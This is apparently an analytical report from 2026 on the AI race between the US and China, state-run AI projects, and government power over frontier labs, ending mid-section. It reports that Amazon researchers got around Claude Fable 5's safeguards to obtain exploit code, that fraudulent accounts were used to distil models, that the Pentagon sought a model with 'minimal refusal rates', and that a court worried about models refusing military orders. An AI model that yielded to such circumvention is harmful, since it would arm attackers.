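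Kimi K3 was near the front in some fields but far behind at cyberattacks, a field that matters for safety. A week after its launch, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and asked it to write working attacks. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models got to step 28.5.

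That field has since become more competitive. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report with the House committee on China that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. But five months is close to six, and within the four to seven months that the British institute had already measured for open models. The bigger change is that anyone can now download a model with this level of skill and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of compute.

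If American companies use their best models internally for longer before releasing them than Chinese companies do, the gap between the two countries' best models is wider than the gap between their public ones.

### A small share of the chips

Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. This was about a million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Meta's lab alone was using.

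The count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024, and the trade continued in 2025, but it would take millions of chips to change the balance much. The count also leaves out computing capacity rented abroad, which probably matters more. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without owning or importing any of them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that another firm ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. However, the count may overstate the computing power of Huawei's chips, because it uses their rated speeds and they may be slower in practice.

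Chinese developers have also used much less compute for each model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a sixteenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and slightly more than 145 for o3, which OpenAI had released almost seven months before Kimi. A company could evidently get within several months of the frontier with a fraction of the leader's compute.

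### Why the gap is so small

There are four common explanations, and US export controls affect each differently. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. US-led controls also cover the machines needed to make those chips.

Chinese engineers have become very good at saving compute. An ordinary language model compares each piece of text with all the others, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the comparisons. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an analyst who says Chinese labs found methods that pick out the most relevant pieces and cut the complexity of the calculation about tenfold. He thinks the shortage of chips forced them to look for such methods. Export controls may therefore have encouraged the efficiency that weakens them. But the savings may be smaller than one would guess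 from the prices. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, V4 Pro cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more, depending on the test.

Open publication also helps Chinese developers. When DeepSeek publishes a model and a technical report, Moonshot and Z.ai can build on the work without repeating every experiment. Chip controls cannot stop this, and the Chinese government encourages it. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It is hard to say how much time openness saves, and American companies can read the same reports. The practice may not last. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models.

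Distillation is the most disputed explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of distillation. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that it forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

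Such records can show that companies collected a great many answers, but not how much their models improved as a result. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has himself said that such copying does not reproduce the full abilities of the American models (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits Kimi K3 to scaling up known methods, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the model's uneven results fit the allegations. That is plausible, because a rival can copy only the answers a model gives, and American developers block many requests for help with cyberattacks.

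The best evidence that distillation matters came in late November. According to an anonymous source in The Business Times, Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds that DeepSeek's flagship has also stalled. Chip controls do not prevent distillation, and they make it more attractive to companies that are short of compute. It is up to the companies that run the American models to stop it, which they can do by detecting and closing suspicious accounts.

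Domestic chips are the least important reason China got this close. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI computing power only in the past year or so, after tighter controls interrupted Nvidia's sales. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that developers also lose time adapting their models because Chinese chips use several incompatible software systems. In the longer term, export controls could help Huawei by guaranteeing it customers, but the limits on chipmaking machines restrict the number and quality of chips it can make.

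Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting computing power abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for large amounts of advanced American computing power that Chinese companies use in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times. The rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until 2027. Unnamed people made these forecasts a week after the rule took effect, and Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that same week. If the forecasts are right, the gap will widen in 2027.

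In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown abilities from those that come from American models, smuggled chips and other American sources. The more China relies on American sources, the more a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. To take the lead, a Chinese company would have to make new discoveries rather than copy them, and it would need enough chips to run the experiments that fail along the way.

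### Developers in other countries

Outside the United States and China, France comes closest to having an independent competitor. Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, trains general models from scratch. Its Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 had 147 and DeepSeek's R1 had 139. In December 2025 Mistral said it had trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, a tiny fraction of the number the leading American developers have.

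The United Kingdom has frontier researchers but no British-owned frontier company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI lists the lab's models as both American and British, but Google owns the lab and supplies its chips. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, under 1 percent of what the fifth-largest American developer was using at the end of 2025.

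South Korea is trying to build its own models. In 2025 the government picked five teams and asked them to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, so the programme could succeed without producing a leading model. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver from the programme after Naver reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. Nvidia has agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips. That would be a large number for one developer, but the government and several companies will share them.

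Companies in Japan and India both train their own models and adapt those of other companies. Japan's Preferred Networks trains its own fairly small models, while Rakuten built one in 2024 on a model from Mistral. Japan's largest stake in the frontier is the investment company SoftBank's share of OpenAI, which was about 11 percent at the end of 2025. India's government had gathered about 38,000 chips for shared use by late 2025. Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up, first adapted a Mistral model and then in February 2026 released one that it had trained itself, with 105 billion parameters (another word for weights), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

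The Gulf states mainly host data centres. The United Arab Emirates plans a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of power, more than two and a half times what OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025. But much of the capacity is for American companies, and the chips need American export licences. Emirati institutes train the Falcon models and have also adapted Qwen. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, is also building data centres.

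Russia has AI developers, but sanctions severely limit their access to chips. The state-controlled bank Sber published a version of its GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters in late 2025, and another bank, T-Bank, builds its models on Qwen.

### What would let a third country lead

A third country would need chips, power, money and researchers on the scale of the American leaders, and it would need to control the chips itself. The Emirates have the money and can supply the power, and Britain has the researchers, but neither can get enough chips without American consent. A government that seized a data centre on its territory would lose its supply of new chips and probably the engineers who know how to use the existing ones.

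A cheaper way to train models could remove that obstacle, but only if its inventors kept it secret, because the American companies could otherwise use it on far more chips. A leading company could also move abroad, but it would have to take its chips and staff. The more realistic possibility is that the United States and China both slow down and others do not. Mistral or a Korean consortium could then catch up by doing what Chinese developers have done since 2023, and an agreement between the two countries would eventually have to include them.

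## Do militaries and state laboratories build frontier systems themselves?

There is no public evidence that any military or state laboratory has trained a frontier model. Governments pay for research, buy models from companies and adapt them. A few state laboratories, most of them in China, train general models from scratch, but with far less compute than the leading companies have.

### Four roles

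A state body can fund other people's research, buy access to a commercial model, or adapt a model by training it further on its own data or changing its safeguards. It can also train a frontier model from scratch. Many bodies do several of these, so the most useful thing to know about each is the most demanding role it plays.

The roles also differ in how much the government depends on a company. A government that buys a model can lose it if the seller withdraws. One that adapts an open-weight model can keep its copy forever, but someone else has to make the next one. Only a government that trains its own frontier models could keep improving them after companies had stopped developing theirs.

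### The American military

The US military mainly buys AI from companies. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. By July 2026 the site had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026), out of about 3 million eligible people. The department counts everyone who has ever used the site, so the total shows little about how many rely on it.

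On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a version of SpaceXAI's Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini. Both additions may handle sensitive information but nothing classified (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT Mil is for work with a lot of documents, such as planning, logistics and travel forms. Anthropic's Claude is missing because the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on how Claude could be used.

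OpenAI supplies ChatGPT Mil under a contract it signed in 2025, worth up to $200 million. The full $200 million would be 0.4 percent of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that xAI, Google and Anthropic received similar contracts, and that OpenAI cannot use data from GenAI.mil to improve its public models. According to DefenseScoop, the Air Force is retiring its in-house chatbot, NIPRGPT, in favour of GenAI.mil, although the Army is keeping some of its existing models.

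The Pentagon has also tried to have a commercial model adapted. Commercial models refuse some requests, including many that involve weapons. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) published a contract document under which OpenAI would supply a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. The Intercept, which published the story, had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. It is unclear what OpenAI agreed to, but by OpenAI's account the Pentagon proposed the wording. Reducing refusals requires different post-training or weaker filters, and OpenAI would have done that work under this contract.

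DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, mainly funds work by others. In 2018 it announced a $2 billion programme of AI research spread over many projects. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, paid teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied models to the contestants. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) also mentions work with DARPA to help people who defend computer networks.

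Fewer public documents describe what intelligence agencies do, but the known cases involve buying and adapting existing models. The CIA said in 2023 that it was building a chatbot to search public information for its analysts. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had installed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model from the year before, on a top-secret cloud with no connection to the internet. Analysts could use the model on classified documents without sending anything to OpenAI.

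### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is an American programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it through its 17 national laboratories. Most of these do civilian research, but three design or engineer nuclear weapons. The mission's official goals include designing weapons systems faster.

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). That is about a tenth of OpenAI's compute budget for one year, and some of it may not be new money. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

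The mission chose 297 projects to fund in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One team is building a detailed simulation of an experimental fusion reactor, another wants to manage underground heat reservoirs, and a third is writing software to run particle accelerators. Twelve of the awards total $159 million. That averages about $13 million each, roughly what Anthropic pays SpaceX for eight hours of computing. The projects are research tools for particular fields, though the department now calls this work "Super Intelligence".

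Eleven companies have promised the Genesis Mission another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. The largest shares are $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Such credits let scientists use the companies' products but do little to help a laboratory build competing ones.

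Companies also supply the general models. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the start-up Reflection AI will provide the models at the national laboratories. The Genesis Mission has also commissioned a model of its own, Genesis-Science-1, from another start-up, Arcee AI. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee finds the compute and does the pretraining and post-training, while the laboratories provide scientific data, set realistic tasks and judge the results. Arcee will publish the weights, so a laboratory can run the model on its own machines and keep the same version for years. Arcee's largest previous model has 400 billion parameters, a seventh as many as Kimi K3.

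The laboratories do own large computers. The table compares some of them with two companies' fleets.

| Computer or company | Approximate H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | 10,000 | Running, with half its time for Genesis |
| Equinox, Argonne | 23,000–25,000 | Planned for 2026 |
| El Capitan, Livermore | 44,000 | Running, mainly for nuclear weapons simulations |
| Solstice, Argonne | 230,000–250,000 | In early development |
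| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | In use at the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | In use at the end of 2025 |

Lux is the first large machine built for Genesis. OLCF, the computing centre that operates it, says it has more than 4,000 AMD chips with a combined peak of 20 exaFLOPS (20 billion billion operations a second) at 8-bit precision. Lux could carry out about one training run on the scale of GPT-4 at a time. Epoch AI says a company with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens at once. Reflection AI alone rents more than four times as much compute from SpaceX as Lux provides.

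The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* promises Solstice 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would give it about 40 percent of the compute SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. But ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, from the computing centre at Argonne, describes both Solstice and Equinox as "still in early stages of development". Lockwood, who keeps notes on supercomputers, found it unclear who would pay for Solstice, where it would be built or what it was for. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, is also getting two new machines, Mission and Vision, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

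State laboratories used to run the largest AI supercomputers. In January 2019, the one with the highest power capacity was Oak Ridge's Summit, at 13 megawatts. By 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, at 280 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing rose from 40 percent to 80 percent over the same period. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.9 times for public machines. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance would grow almost sixfold in five years.

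The Department of Energy funds research, buys and adapts commercial models, and commissions smaller models. If it built the Solstice supercomputer and gave most of the machine to a single project, it could train a large general model. It has not published a plan to do this.

### China's armed forces and state laboratories

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, also gets much of its AI from outside suppliers. The best public evidence is its purchasing records. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020. The study estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Much of the equipment had a narrow purpose, such as steering a drone or predicting when a vehicle would need repair.

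A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covered 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes won many of them, but nearly three quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two were companies that reported no state ownership. The PLA can therefore use commercial AI without owning the companies that develop it.

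The academies of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) adapt open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, had turned an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no way to take the weights back. The PLA now has strong Chinese models to choose from. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Tenders show what the military wants, which may differ from what it receives or uses.

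Purchasing records are also poor evidence about secret work, because the PLA does not advertise its most sensitive projects. The records show that ordinary units buy and adapt AI systems, but they cannot rule out a separate project somewhere like the National University of Defense Technology, which built the Tianhe supercomputers.

China's civilian state laboratories have gone further than America's in building large models. The government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters in 2021, when few companies anywhere had built one that large. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains the Intern family of models from scratch, and state-owned China Telecom has trained large models on Chinese chips. These organizations know how to carry out every step of building a large model, but private companies have since made China's best-known models, and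 the state laboratories have to compete with them for scarce chips.

### Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom

Russia's military is known mainly for narrow systems. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used a small Nvidia computer to find targets by itself. A drone like this needs only a small chip and a model trained to recognise vehicles, so it isn't evidence of a frontier project.

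The clearest known case of a military training its own language model is Israel's. In March 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, had built one from intercepted Arabic conversations because commercial models handled the spoken dialects too poorly. Reservists who had worked at large American technology companies helped build it. The model was for surveillance, and Israel's military still relied on American companies for general AI and cloud services. The unit could keep its own model, but suppliers could withdraw the services it rented. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of them after reports that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

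The United Kingdom buys and tests technology that companies build. Its Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million cloud contract with Google in 2025, and its AI Security Institute examines companies' models but does not train competing ones.

### Could a secret frontier project exist?

Intelligence agencies have hidden technical leads before. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, several years before American academics published it in the 1970s. The agency kept this secret until 1997. But the discovery took a few talented people and very little equipment, while a frontier model needs resources that are much harder to hide.

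To match SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025, a secret project would need about 243,000 GB200 chips. Outsiders might not notice that many missing chips, because they make up only about 4 percent of the world's AI compute, and the range in Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute is more than twice that amount. People inside the industry would be more likely to notice, because few companies make advanced chips, memory and servers, and many of their employees would see an order worth billions of dollars from an unfamiliar customer.

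Electricity use is harder to disguise. The project would draw 560 to 860 megawatts, and a site using that much power needs substations, high-voltage lines and rows of cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. The National Security Agency's data centre in Utah, which opened in the early 2010s, was built for 65 megawatts. Journalists wrote about it before it was finished, and the agency could hide only what happened inside. Several smaller sites would each attract less attention, but they would need fast connections to train one model together.

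The public might not notice the spending in the United States, where Congress approves a classified intelligence budget and only the total is public. That total was about $106 billion in 2024, and renting the chips would cost between $7 billion and $24 billion a year, or 7 to 23 percent of it. But the committees that oversee the budget would have to know, and other intelligence programmes would probably have to shrink.

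A government building a frontier system in secret would want hundreds of experienced researchers, and their colleagues would notice if many of the best left for jobs they could not describe. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. A halt in publication would be a weaker clue now, since AI companies already leave much of their best research unpublished. But the companies track their rivals' hiring closely, and nobody has reported an unexplained loss of senior staff.

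China's government could keep a project out of the news more easily, but it would have more trouble getting enough chips. A fleet of chips the size of SpaceXAI's would have used around 60 percent of the leading AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. That would have left the country's own developers badly short of compute, but they kept releasing strong models.

A smaller project would be much easier to hide. A fleet of 50,000 H100-equivalents needs 45 to 70 megawatts, about as much as the Utah data centre. It could probably train a model several months or a year behind the leaders, judging by what Chinese start-ups have done with limited compute. Such a model might be useful to a government that distrusts every supplier, or wants to train on data that no company may see. But most governments could get a better model sooner by buying one or downloading an open-weight one.

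A classified copy of a company's model would be almost impossible to detect from outside, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Each eight-chip server in Lux has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, so a single server could hold the model. A few rooms of such servers could serve thousands of analysts, and some of the servers could be used to train the model further on secret data. In January 2025 OpenAI already agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three US weapons laboratories.

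Such a copy starts out as capable as the original and can become more dangerous if the government removes its safeguards. It goes out of date within months unless the company keeps supplying new versions. Employees at the company would know that they had handed over the weights, but they might not know what the government did with them.

Governments may also find it easier to hide the training of a new model, because they could use a cloud company's chips instead of building their own site. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on data centres for US government customers, including those that handle secret and top-secret work. The plans add nearly 1.3 gigawatts, almost as much power as Anthropic was reportedly using in total at the end of that year. Many agencies will share this capacity, and most will probably use it to run finished models. But satellite photographs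 of the buildings will look the same whether the chips are running finished models or training a frontier model. To tell the difference, an inspector would need the cloud company's records of who used the chips and for how long.

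## Could a government take control of a company's frontier project?

A government could take over a frontier project, but in the United States an open takeover would almost certainly need a new law. In 2026 the US government blocked access to two of Anthropic's models for almost three weeks and moved most of the military's classified work to the company's rivals. Throughout, Anthropic's managers kept deciding what to train and how.

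### Six degrees of control

State control means a government can make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying a system. These include what to train, how much compute to use, which safety tests to require, who may use the result and when to stop. A government can put a lot of pressure on a company without having this much control.

| Degree of control | What the government decides | American legal power | Use on frontier developers by December 2026 |
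|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | How its own staff use a model, and which suppliers to drop | Procurement law | Pentagon dropped Anthropic |
| Testing before release | What officials test before the public gets a model | Mostly voluntary | Executive order of June 2026 |
| Export-control order | Who may have access | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | In force against Anthropic for 18 days |
| Compelled production | Which orders a company must fill first | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Reporting rules in 2023, a threat in 2026 |
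| Part ownership | Whatever its shares entitle it to | The company's consent, or a new law | Reported talks |
| Full nationalisation | Everything | An act of Congress, with compensation | Proposals only |

Government testing before release depends on the companies' cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

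The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report large training runs, and President Trump revoked that requirement in 2025. It is less clear that the act could force a company to make something it does not already sell, such as a model retrained never to refuse a request.

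A government can own part of a company without controlling it. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised, but it got no seat on the board.

The US Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion by mid-2026, so nationalising that one company would cost about as much as the US military does in a year.

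### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations that find and repair software flaws. The administration had already tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac.

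Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for all customers.

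The government acted because researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

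The danger was probably smaller than Sacks suggested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company later tested could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and the government lifted the order.

The legal basis was also weak. Under the export-control law, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a particular export immediately and without public notice. The department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States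 can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as releasing the technology is a considerable stretch. Rozenshtein points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already.

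Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions on 26 June. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Sobhan reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

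OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, because the administration asked it to and without being ordered, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Seeing the government act against Anthropic may have made OpenAI more willing to agree.

So officials can take a model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, on doubtful legal grounds, and get concessions before a court rules on whether they had the authority. That gives them a great deal of power over how models are used, but they got much less power over development. The government did not take the weights or tell Anthropic what to train next, and the order did not stop the company's American staff from using the models for research.

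The order did affect development in one way, by cutting off foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that these could include researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A longer ban could have badly slowed Anthropic's research, but slowing a project is much easier than running it. The promise to cooperate on future models may matter more in the long run if officials come to expect a say before training begins.

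### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not see directly how the military used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

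On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that the military cannot do without it.

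Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, while Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in its appeal brief. The challenges to the two designations went to different courts.

In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation and the wider bans. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The government had already retreated from part of its position. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that its lawyers had told the court that contractors could still use Claude for non-military work.

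In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Lin had found that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it, so the company could not cause such a failure remotely. But a model could still refuse an order because of how Anthropic trained it, which is a reasonable concern for an army.

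The case may not be over. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words suggest that lawmakers had different threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it.

Meanwhile the Pentagon changed suppliers. An order of 6 March gave its staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute, because the leading model changes so often (Vincent,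 *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

The military needed about six months to replace a supplier it had built into its classified systems, and it could do so only because OpenAI and others had models of similar quality. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it never accepted the Pentagon's terms. The dispute was only about what the military could do with a finished model, and the Pentagon never asked to direct the company's research. Hegseth threatened to compel production, which would have come closer to that, but he did not carry out the threat.

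### How Beijing controls its companies

The Chinese government has more ways to control a company, and courts constrain it less. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 generative AI services. The rules exempt models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in China, so they too mainly control use.

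The Communist Party also has members inside the companies. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate a Party organisation, and large technology companies generally have a Party committee. In state-owned companies, the committee reviews major decisions before the board does. In private companies, the committee's influence varies and is hard to see from outside, but it gives officials a channel to management.

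Small shareholdings can also give the state a formal vote. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary runs the Chinese version of TikTok, and officials seem to have cared mostly about what people could see on it. Local government funds have also invested in Z.ai.

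Beijing's influence over chips affects development more directly. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and the model came out late. This is one of the few public cases of a government influencing how a company trained a leading model. The next month, China's internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

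The Chinese government can keep researchers in the country. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Other reports said some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. A 2010 law also lets the state requisition private property when it mobilises for war, with compensation afterwards.

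China's government already has most of the legal power it would need to take control of DeepSeek or Moonshot, and could probably do so within days. It has let both companies choose their own research and publish their best models, presumably because they have done well that way. The more useful comparison with the United States is therefore how much each government wants control and what it would give up to get it.

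### Why a government might take over

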